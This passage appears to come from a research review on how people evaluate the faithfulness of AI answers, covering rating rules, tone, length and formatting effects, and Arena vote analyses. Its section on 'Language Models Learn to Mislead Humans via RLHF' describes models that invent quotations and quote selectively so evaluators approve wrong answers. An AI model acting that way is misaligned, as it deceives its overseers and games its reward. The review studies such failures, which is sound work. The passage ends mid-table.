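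Jacovi and colleagues had outside raters take documents from the web, in fields such as finance, medicine and law, and write requests that called for long answers. The raters had to avoid creative writing, mathematics, and anything that needed expert knowledge or an interpretation of the author's intent. The team then checked every example by hand and discarded trivial requests and documents left unreadable by PDF text extraction. These exclusions make it easier to judge whether a document supports an answer, but they remove many of the requests on which evaluators would disagree.

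The eligibility check is lenient. It disqualifies an answer only if all three judge models decide that the answer does not meet the request. On 450 answers with human labels, the judges appear to have caught only 37, 26 and 19 percent of the answers that people had called ineligible. (The published table does not say which class it treats as positive, but if it were the eligible answers, the judges would have rejected most of the good ones.) Because all three must agree, the check would catch at most 19 percent of the ineligible answers, the share caught by the weakest judge. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to keep the focus on grounding and remove only the worst answers.

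Even so, the gate changed which model ranked first. Gemini 1.5 Flash led Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental by 85.8 to 85.6 before the gate was applied and trailed it by 82.9 to 83.6 afterwards. Both gaps are within the margin of error, so the swap mostly reflects how close the two models were.

Version 2, which Cheng and colleagues released in December 2025, has improved judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score at the time, 74.2, compared with 83.6 for the leader in the first version. Scores from different judges aren't comparable, so the lower score doesn't mean models had become less faithful.

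The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* put factual correctness first, followed by consistency with the project's ethical framework, faithfulness to the prompt, completeness, quality of reasoning and overall usefulness. "Faithfulness to the prompt" means answering what the user asked, which is closer to instruction adherence than to grounding. Invented quotations, references and statistics count as critical errors that usually outweigh an answer's merits.

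Under a strict ordering, a trivial difference on the top criterion outweighs a large difference on a lower one. The researchers avoid this problem by calling their order approximate, but that leaves some of the weighting to the evaluator.

### The verdict on the ticket answers

When evaluators make one overall choice, either ticket answer can win. An evaluator who pictures the customer at the ticket office may prefer A because it warns her about the fee, and money arriving a few days late does little harm. An evaluator who works for the railway may prefer B because A includes a promise that isn't in the notice.

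Ignoring length, both answers tell the customer that she can get her money back, so both should pass an initial check like the one in FACTS Grounding. A then fails on support because of the delivery time, and B wins. But if the researchers decide that an answer must mention the fee to meet the request, B fails the initial check and A still fails on support, so neither scores anything.

With an ordered list, the winner depends on whether support ranks above completeness. B would probably win on the scholars' list. An evaluator who knew that refunds usually took five working days might accept that detail as factually correct. But the list places faithfulness to the prompt before completeness, and A ignored the instruction to use only the notice.

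| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | Has the fee and a warmer tone | Has no unsupported claim | Depends on the evaluator |
| Gate: answers the question; then support | Passes, then fails | Passes both | B |
| Gate: answers the question and gives the fee; then support | Passes, then fails | Fails at the gate | Neither |
| Order: support, then completeness | Worse on support | Better on support | B |
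| Order: completeness, then support | Has the fee | Lacks the fee | A |

Researchers should therefore choose the rule before they collect ratings, and publish the verdict on each criterion as well as the combined one. A reader who cares more about the fee than the delivery time can then apply a different rule to the same data.

### Telling wording from substance

Telling evaluators to ignore presentation does not show them how. It is easier if they settle the content before they think about the writing. One way to do this, which is a recommendation and not a tested protocol, has five steps:

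1. Match the claims that both answers make, even if the wording differs.
2. List the claims that only one answer makes.
3. Check each of these against the source, and against the request to see whether the user needs it.
4. Check the shared claims too. An error in both answers won't affect the choice, but it may mean that neither is usable.
5. Decide which answer has the better content. Compare presentation only if the content is equally good, and record that verdict separately.

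Both ticket answers say that the customer can get a refund to her card. Only A mentions the fee, which the notice supports, and the five working days, which it does not. B states the deadline as a rule, while A says only that her train leaves in more than 48 hours.

That last difference is easy to miss, but it matters because the train leaves in three days and refunds stop 48 hours before departure, so she has about a day left to apply. B gives her the rule she needs to work this out, while A reassures her that she qualifies and gives her no reason to hurry. An evaluator comparing the answers as a whole might see only that A has the fee and B doesn't. An evaluator who has matched the claims has to weigh the fee against the deadline, and then count the delivery time against A. Many evaluators would then choose B without considering the warmth of A's wording.

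Confidence is the hardest feature to classify. "You can get a refund" and "Good news, you can get a refund" make the same claim in different tones, but "You are guaranteed a refund" makes a stronger claim. A change in confidence belongs in step 3, with the content, if it changes what evidence the source must contain to support the claim.

Researchers can also test whether wording influenced the ratings by rewriting both answers in the same plain style and showing them to new evaluators. If the preference reverses, presentation probably decided the original choice. However, the rewriting may also change the content.

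*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* gives some idea of how hard it is to change only one feature of an answer. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer messages with and without an instruction to adopt one of 13 styles, such as "friendly" or "professional". To control for length, they gave both versions the same target word count, based on the average length of five answers written without a limit. An automated judge then picked the answer in each pair that showed a named style more strongly.

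The instruction usually affected other styles too. In 59 percent of pairings of a requested style with a different judged style, the win rate moved at least 10 points away from 50 percent. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B was asked to be friendly in everyday conversation, its answers beat the neutral ones on professionalism only 37.6 percent of the time. Cho and colleagues attribute such shifts partly to the models' choice of content as well as wording. A friendlier version of answer B might therefore contain a new claim. The judge was a language model, so some of the shifts may instead reflect its own associations between styles. Human evaluators could well have similar associations.

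Content can also affect judgements of style. Jangra and colleagues gave automated methods a sample of someone's writing and tested whether they could pick which of two other texts was closer in style. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 96 percent of the time when the wrong text was a different kind of writing, such as a news report instead of a song lyric, but 81 percent when it was the same kind of writing by another author. The accuracy of BLEU, a simple measure of how many words and phrases two texts share, fell from 87 to 70 percent. Different kinds of writing do differ in style, so subject matter doesn't explain the whole drop. But BLEU's accuracy suggests that many of the "style" comparisons were easy to get right from content.

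These results are a reason to ask about content and presentation separately, and not to assume that the two ratings are independent. If answer A wins on both, the evaluator may have liked its tone and then judged its content generously. Someone else can use the list of unmatched claims to check the content rating.

### Reasons behind a choice

Written reasons can show what an evaluator compared. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and economics. The specialists compared answers, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to questions from Reddit, and explained each choice in a paragraph. They spent 15 to 30 minutes per question, far longer than the minute that *PADMÉ* suggests.

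The researchers read 50 of these explanations and 50 by crowd workers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 and the crowd workers in 20. Completeness was a deciding factor 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowd workers. The crowd workers based their choices on conciseness or specific detail more often than the experts did, but both groups most often based them on how easy the answer was to understand.

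Xu and colleagues' conclusion that experts are better judges of factuality than crowd workers is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. The two groups compared different answers to different questions. The experts had to write a paragraph, while the crowd workers' explanations were optional and about a third as long, which left less room to mention anything. People can also check a fact without mentioning it, or mention factuality but judge it incorrectly.

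The comparison is even less direct for grounding. The WebGPT workers generally judged factuality by checking whether the supplied documents supported a statement. Xu and colleagues treat this as a limitation, since the documents covered only part of what a good answer needed. But checking against the document is the right method when an answer is supposed to stay within it. An expert on rail travel might approve the five working days from experience, while a crowd worker who knew nothing about refunds would look in the notice and see that the figure isn't there.

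Experts also disagreed about which answer was better. In the four fields with more than one expert, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute this to reasonable differences in how people value completeness, accuracy and clarity, rather than to a failure by either expert. They advise rating these qualities separately instead of asking for a single overall preference.

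Raters give the most useful reasons when they name a claim and the passage that bears on it. Another person can verify "A says five working days, and the notice gives no delivery time" in seconds, whereas "B is more accurate" could describe a careful check or a vague impression.

### Pairs in which both answers fail

A pairwise choice can hide the fact that neither answer is faithful. Suppose both ticket answers stated that the money would arrive within five working days. An evaluator might prefer B because it is shorter, and the record would show only that B was rated better. A model trained on that choice would learn from an unfaithful answer. Win rates have the same problem, because a system that wins 60 percent of its comparisons could be faithful in nearly all of its answers or in hardly any.

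The explanations collected by Xu and colleagues include a similar case, though the fault was an omission. An expert compared two answers to the question of why people go bald on top but not at the sides. One answer gave a hormonal cause and an environmental one, and the other gave a single theory. The expert preferred the answer with two causes but added that both had missed a third major cause, genetics. The preference alone would not have shown that the better answer was incomplete.

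A "both fail" option helps because it separates pairs of good answers from pairs of bad ones, which a single "no preference" option would combine. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, the scholars could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both Fail", with ties reserved for answers of comparably high quality. The model trained on expert-written answers won 51.3 percent of judgements and the baseline won 14.4 percent. Another 19.8 percent were ties, and both answers failed in the remaining 14.4 percent.

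The scholars differed widely, however, on what counted as failure. One chose "Both Fail" for 32 percent of the pairs in that comparison, while the other two chose it for 6 and 5 percent. This helps explain why agreement across the whole study was so low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.14), even though each scholar preferred the trained model overall.

The scholars' verdicts of failure also seem to have depended on which answer was shown alongside. The baseline's answers appeared in two comparisons, each with a different trained model. In one comparison, one of the scholars marked 21 pairs "Both Fail", meaning that the baseline's answer was inadequate each time. The published percentages imply that in the other comparison, the same scholar chose "Both Fail" for only one of those 21 questions and preferred the trained model for six, so the other 14 must have been ties or wins for the baseline. If the baseline's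 answers were the same both times, as they appear to have been, the scholar accepted 14 answers in this comparison that were marked as failures in the first.

For grounding, it is safer for the evaluator to check each answer against the source and record any unsupported claims before choosing the better one. This takes longer, but if both answers promise delivery in five working days and the source doesn't support that, both are recorded as failures, whichever one she prefers.

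When the same project collected training data, experts similarly labelled individual model answers "great", "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and rewrote answers where necessary. The researchers then paired each approved answer with an unacceptable one. An expert had written or edited the approved answer in 91 percent of the 5,386 pairs. An unacceptable answer could therefore not become the preferred example just because the other models' answers were worse.

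## Experiments that vary wording while errors are known

The answers in an ordinary side-by-side study differ in many ways at once. If evaluators prefer the longer and more confident answer, they may like its length, its confidence or its content, and often nobody knows for certain which answer has more errors. Researchers can better identify the reason for a preference by altering the answers. They can plant errors, as Krishna and colleagues did, or change the tone and see whether people still catch the mistakes.

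The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now outdated, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Those models' error rates are a poor guide to current models. But the experiments mainly measure how people read, which has presumably changed less, and researchers retested some of the findings in 2025 and 2026.

### What an overall score takes into account

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined how much an overall quality score depends on errors. They collected 900 texts, most written by four models and the rest by people. Each text summarized a news article, described a product from a specification, or explained how to do something. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten types of error, so that the error checklist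 could not influence the scores.

One type of error was "inconsistency", which meant misrepresenting or changing information from the request. In the summarization task, the request included the article, so inconsistency there is close to unfaithfulness. But it may not cover additions such as the promise of five working days, which doesn't change anything in the railway's notice.

The researchers then used a Lasso regression to predict the scores from the error marks. If $s_i$ is the score of text $i$, and $e_{ik}$ is 1 when that text has error type $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the usual form of the method chooses a baseline $s_0$ and weights $w_k$ to minimize

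$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(s_i - s_0 + \sum_k w_k e_{ik}\Big)^2 + \alpha\sum_k |w_k|$$

The weight $w_k$ is the number of points a text loses for error $k$, and the second term, with $\alpha = 0.01$, pushes small weights to zero. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The four types with zero weight were also the rarest.

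The penalty term shrinks the weights of rare errors more, so it does not explain why refusals had the largest weight. Crowd workers marked refusals in about 2 percent of texts, and factual errors and inconsistency in about 6 percent each. Noise in the marks is a more serious concern. Agreement between markers, measured by the chance-corrected Gwet's AC1, was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. If markers overlooked many factual errors, the regression treated those texts as having none, which would understate how much factual errors lower the overall score. The low weight is therefore good evidence that an overall score is a poor way to detect factual errors, but weaker evidence that people don't mind the ones they notice.

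Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people can judge one criterion at a time. In some pairs, they replaced one answer with the same model's answer to a different request. People correctly rated the mismatched answer lower over 97 percent of the time. But crowd workers also marked the mismatched answers worse on factual accuracy and self-contradiction, even though neither depends on the question and the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. For example, someone might mark an accurate answer about luggage as factually wrong because it appears under the question about ticket refunds.

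The annotators did not mark the mismatched answers down for repetition, refusal or formatting, which are easy to see. The two criteria on which scores fell both take effort to check. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and then use it to judge the harder criteria.

The people who marked errors also gave overall scores, which correlated with the marks more strongly than the separate group's scores did. The researchers attribute this to the checklist priming people to weigh errors more heavily. A person's general impression of an answer could produce the same pattern, because someone who disliked an answer might both score it low and mark more errors in it.

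### Confident wording

In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues had models answer the same kinds of request under different instructions about tone. One told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a fifth set of answers had no such instruction. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 answers without seeing the instructions.

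Changing the tone could also change the number of real errors, so the researchers themselves checked a subset of 300 examples for each error type. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate to 24 percent, from 3.5 percent with no instruction. The comparison excludes refusals.

| Instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
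|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd workers reported too few errors in every row, and the shortfall was largest for assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about a quarter of the assertive answers, while crowd workers marked factual errors in about one in 45. The researchers conclude that people trust assertive answers more and catch fewer of their errors.

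The crowd's figures are stronger evidence than the researchers'. The researchers' percentages for factual errors correspond to 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, too few to establish that assertive answers had more errors. For inconsistency, the counts are 7 of 48 and 11 of 57. The crowd judged several times as many answers, and the share they marked was about two thirds lower for assertive answers on both criteria. Even if the true error rate was the same for both tones, people reported fewer errors in the assertive answers.

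Tone alone may not have been responsible, because the models wrote a new answer each time. When someone asked for a sloe gin recipe, the cautious version of one model said it didn't know and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, while the assertive version gave a recipe. A reader might well mark the first answer as wrong because it seems unhelpful, as happened with the mismatched answers. Some of the extra marks on cautious answers could therefore be mistaken. The table doesn't show whether they are, because it compares overall rates and doesn't match each crowd mark to a confirmed error. The researchers also knew their hypothesis and could recognize the tone of the answers they checked, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

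Complex language had no such effect. Crowd workers marked factual errors in 5.1 percent of the simply worded answers, while the researchers found them in 25.0 percent. For the complex answers, the figures were 4.4 and 18.6 percent. In both cases, the crowd workers marked errors in between a fifth and a quarter as many answers as the researchers did.

A later experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), showed 800 crowd workers one image each with a short description, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations had no inserted errors. In others, the researchers had left out a necessary step, introduced a contradiction, or added an unsupported claim, meaning a detail found in neither the image nor the description. Without having a model write a new answer, they then varied the tone by substituting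 words such as "might" and "perhaps" for the hedged version and "definitely" and "clear" for the confident one.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They flagged 66 percent of explanations with an invented detail, 69 percent of those with a contradiction, and 39 percent of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16 percent of the clean explanations. They flagged 50.4 percent of explanations with hedged wording, 47.0 percent of those with neutral wording, and 40.5 percent of those with confident wording. Tone did not clearly affect how much participants agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system.

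The confident versions also claimed more than the hedged ones, so if anything they gave readers more to object to, and readers objected less.

The rates by tone seem to include explanations without errors, because they average about 46 percent, below the 58 percent average for the three kinds of flawed explanation. So part of the drop may come from people raising fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that people did miss more real errors. The subject also matters, since people may read a moral argument differently from a summary of a lease.

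*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) uses a similar approach to study persuasion. Researchers had a model add hedges or assertive phrases to a finished answer without changing its content or level of detail. They used the model's default answers as the neutral version because those answers had no words such as "might" or "possibly". Customers may already find such answers fairly confident.

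### Length, language mistakes and planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, took 40 general questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each. Some answers were correct, some had one or several minor factual errors, some had several major ones, and some were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind was written at about 100 words and at about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

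Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors could be absurd, as in an answer that recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

In all, 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 pairs, each choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji call them experts, although their expertise was in English and not in the subjects of the questions. GPT-4 also judged the pairs. The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which everyone starts near 1,000 and the expected score of A against B, counting a tie as half a win, is

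$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

| Answer | Crowd: long | Crowd: short | Experts: long | Experts: short | GPT-4: long | GPT-4: short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 | 1482 | 1096 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 | 1415 | 988 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 | 1206 | 851 |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 | 861 | 710 |
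| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 | 1213 | 824 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 | 771 | 582 |

Crowd workers rated every long answer above every short one. By the rating formula, a long answer with several major errors would score 58 percent against a short correct one among crowd workers, but 31 percent among experts and 21 percent with GPT-4. Against the same flawed answer, a long correct one would score 59 percent among crowd workers, 83 percent among experts and 97 percent with GPT-4. The crowd workers' preference for the correct long answer was weak, even though the flawed one recommended ten cups of coffee.

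The experts were fairly tolerant of language mistakes. They rated a long answer with bad grammar far above one with major factual errors, while GPT-4 did the reverse. GPT-4 had also written the answers, so its ratings may partly reflect a bias toward its own prose.

Some of the rating gaps are too small to interpret. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so chance could easily have reversed their near tie between a short correct answer (1029) and a long one with several minor errors (1024). Length also affected content, since a 50-word answer has room for less advice and a reader may reasonably want more. That doesn't justify preferring the long answer with major errors, but it means the ratings don't isolate any effect of length on raters' ability to find mistakes. The raters had no source to check the answers against, so the experiment concerns factuality rather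 than faithfulness.

Asking about accuracy separately is a common remedy, but it is useful only if evaluators check the answers' accuracy. It did not help the crowd workers. When they judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, their accuracy ratings were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with major errors. Wu and Aji found that the experts distinguished the two much better, though not perfectly.

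*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the length of an answer affects people's ability to detect errors in it. In the experiment, 24 people judged GPT-5's answers to 15 critical thinking questions, such as whether a given statement depends on a certain assumption. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had reversed the conclusion but left the reasoning above it intact, so a careful reader could spot the mismatch.

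People judged wrong answers correctly 25 percent of the time when the answers were short, 54 percent when they were medium length and 31 percent when they were long. For correct answers, accuracy was 72 to 81 percent. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot".

That seems premature, because dividing seven wrong answers among three lengths leaves only two or three in each group. The researchers also sorted the answers by length afterwards instead of writing each one at several lengths, so one unusually easy question in the medium group could produce the whole pattern. The confidence intervals overlap too, at 13 to 42 percent for short answers and 36 to 71 percent for medium ones. There is stronger evidence that people mostly agreed with the model, even when its conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it.

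Other recent experiments add an explanation to a bare answer, which makes it longer but also gives the reader reasons. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to submit the model's answer as their own, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that, in the same work, showing sources made people rely less on wrong answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested a different task from checking an answer against a document. Its 28 participants tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61 to 63 percent.

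### Formatting

There is much less experimental evidence on how formatting affects human evaluators. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) is mainly about automated judges, but an appendix describes a test with people. In each of 30 pairs, the content was the same, but one version had headings, bullet points and bold type and the other was plain prose. Two annotators, one of whom was Soumik, chose the version they would prefer to read and use. They saw the pairs, and the two versions within each pair, in random order.

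The two annotators chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the result is consistent with no overall preference. One chose it in 63 percent of pairs and the other in half. They agreed on 53 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.06.

Even this margin is probably too narrow for people in general, because the 60 choices came from two people looking at the same 30 pairs, and one of them had designed the test. Soumik excluded a third volunteer who had picked "Response 1" every time.

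The difference between human and automated judges is more convincing. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version 97 percent of the time and three other models chose it 73 to 90 percent of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the human figure at 53 percent. But the test had no planted errors, and nobody asked the annotators which version was better supported, so it doesn't show whether bullet points make an unsupported claim harder to notice.

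### Invented evidence for a wrong answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to checking an answer against a document. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people approve of, and a language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues tested whether this training makes a model's wrong answers harder to detect.

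The experiment used questions with one right and one wrong option, about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. A small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, picked an option and argued for it. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They saw the question, passage and argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers had already dropped candidates who agreed blindly with the model during evaluator training.

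The researchers trained the model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other on general preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers.

| Measure | Passage-specific reward: before | After | General reward: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 41.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
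| All evaluation errors | 42.9% | 58.5% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points respectively, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated false approvals only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. With the passage-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

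The trained model's arguments contained fabricated evidence that evaluators missed. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model gave a loose argument for the wrong option. After training, it supported the same option with fabricated quotations attributed to the passage, which included researchers' names and sums in the billions. The evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. The model had also invented evidence before training, but that evidence was often irrelevant or even supported the other option.

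Sometimes the trained model quoted selectively instead. One question asked whether the Belphins, beings in a story, were robots or aliens. The right answer was robots, but the model quoted fragments that fitted aliens, and the evaluator accepted them as the evidence needed. An evaluator can catch an invented quotation by searching the text for it, but catching selective quotation requires finding the passages the model left out.

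Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise serious doubts about how the model came to argue like this. They examined the code and found that neither reward model had been given the passages, so both could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model was given only the start of each passage during training. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, that part did not contain enough to determine the answer, so the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead.

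Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. In another run, they kept the newer model but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still did not rise while accuracy fell, so missing text was not the only cause of the original result. The original paper did not mention the missing information, but Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended it as realistic because human evaluators often lack the time to read everything.

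This undermines the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the finding about human evaluators less. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the ratings, and the evaluators had the whole passage. However the model learned to write its arguments, evaluators with three minutes approved its wrong answers more often when it invented or selected evidence well.

### Whether the time limit explains the result

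At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a passage of 5,000 tokens takes around 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, an evaluator could read perhaps a fifth of it, and less after reading the argument. One could object that anyone would make mistakes under those conditions.

The time limit alone cannot explain the increase in false approvals, because it was the same before and after training. Evaluators did not give the trained model less attention either, since on average they used the full three minutes for both versions. Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for choosing the right option, regardless of its argument. Under the same time limit, people approved its wrong answers much less often than those of the models trained on human preferences. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, so many evaluators chose "unsure", which counted as not approving.

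But the increase may still depend on the time limit. Persuasive evidence could have more effect when time is short, because evaluators may trust a quotation they cannot search for. Everyone used all the available time, which suggests that many wanted more. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits, such as ten minutes or an hour, so we can't tell from their data whether more time would narrow or close the gap between the two versions. The questions are answerable, since the dataset's right answers came from people who read without a time limit, but those readers were not also given a persuasive argument for the wrong option.

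The other experiments did not vary time either. Hosking and colleagues told people to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but judging by their pay, these people typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for a list of errors. Wu and Aji's experts took about two minutes per pair, and their crowd workers could submit after 20 seconds. The annotators for Niwa and colleagues needed about three minutes for a single claim. Two minutes may be enough to notice absurd advice about coffee, but not to discover that a plausible figure in an answer appears nowhere in a long document.

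### What the designs identify together

Two experiments together make it likely that confident wording causes people to report fewer errors. Hosking and colleagues used errors that models really made, but the content changed along with the tone. Park and colleagues kept the content nearly fixed but planted the errors themselves. The two results support each other because neither experiment has the other's weakness.

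Neither experiment establishes how much of this is a loss of accuracy. Suppose people flag 60 percent of flawed answers and 20 percent of sound ones when the wording is cautious. If confident wording lowers these figures to 50 and 10 percent, people have become more reluctant to object, but the gap between flawed and sound answers is still 40 points. If it lowers them to 50 and 20 percent, the gap has shrunk to 30 points and people have become worse at telling the answers apart. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to report the rates for flawed and sound answers separately for each tone.

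Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors shows that crowd evaluators can prefer a longer answer that is plainly worse, and the passage experiment shows that evaluators can approve incorrect answers even with the source on the screen. These are separate problems, because the crowd evaluators may not have checked anything, whereas the well-paid readers in the passage experiment tried to check and failed. Closer attention might solve the first problem, but the second may need more time or better tools for finding the relevant text.

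Researchers could use the railway notice for a more direct test. They would write two answers that differ only in whether they promise a refund within five working days, then add an opening line such as "I know this policy well" to half the copies. The line changes the tone without strengthening any claim about refunds. They would place the notice within a much longer set of conditions, give some people one minute and others unlimited time, and ask everyone to mark any claim the document does not support.

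## What votes in public model comparisons reward

Researchers who plant errors in answers know what is wrong with each one, but they also choose the questions and usually pay people to read the answers. On public comparison sites, people ask whatever they like and cast hundreds of thousands of votes for free, but nobody knows in advance which answers contain unsupported claims.

The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can prefer either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and then sees which models wrote them. Most of these votes provide little direct evidence about faithfulness because there is no source to check the answers against, but they show what people reward when nobody tells them what to judge. On two related sites the answers come with citations, so the votes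 are more relevant to whether sources support the answers.

### From votes to a ranking

Most of these sites rank models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each model a strength $\beta$, and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A logistic regression finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A's strength is 0.3 higher than model B's, A should win about 57 percent of the time. Sites usually convert the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment, on which a lead of 0.3 is about 52 points. Two models don't need to have been compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them.

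The predictions depend only on differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every $\beta$ does not change them. Like win rates, the ratings therefore cannot measure how faithful any model is.

Analysts must also decide how to treat votes with no winner. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 Arena votes, of which 17 percent were ties and 15 percent were "both bad". Analysts can count a tie as half a win for each model, but if they drop the "both bad" votes, they lose the record of pairs in which both answers failed.

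### Adjusting for presentation

In 2024, some people wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and the Claude models so low. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, suspected that visitors were partly voting for long, heavily formatted answers. The method it introduced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) is called *style control*, and it adds the difference in each presentation feature to the regression:

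$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature $f$ answer A has than answer B, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The $\beta$ values then rank the models with the measured features held equal.

Each extra standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{\gamma_f}$. Suppose bold text raises the odds by 19 percent. In an even match, the odds go from 1 to 1.19, and the probability of winning goes from 50 percent to $1.19/2.19$, or about 54 percent. If A would have won 80 percent of the time without it, the odds go from 4 to 4.76, but the probability rises only to about 83 percent.

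LMSYS controlled for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, because 20 extra tokens matter more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, which raises the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match to about 56 percent. The other three coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to have more lists.

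With all four features controlled, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that an unmeasured factor could make an answer both longer and better. Its example was a reasoning question, where working through the steps lengthens the answer and may also make it more likely to be right.

### Bold text and vocabulary in French votes

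The largest recent study of this kind uses votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that visitors need no account and are not paid, and that schools and universities use the site heavily.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed the French-language votes that had a winner. They reconstructed what was on the screen at the time of each vote, because about 11 percent of the conversations continued afterwards. Their analysis of formatting covers 137,113 votes on 116 models. A fuller analysis adds length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, and covers the 127,092 votes for which all of these could be measured. The figures below are the changes in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature.

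| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
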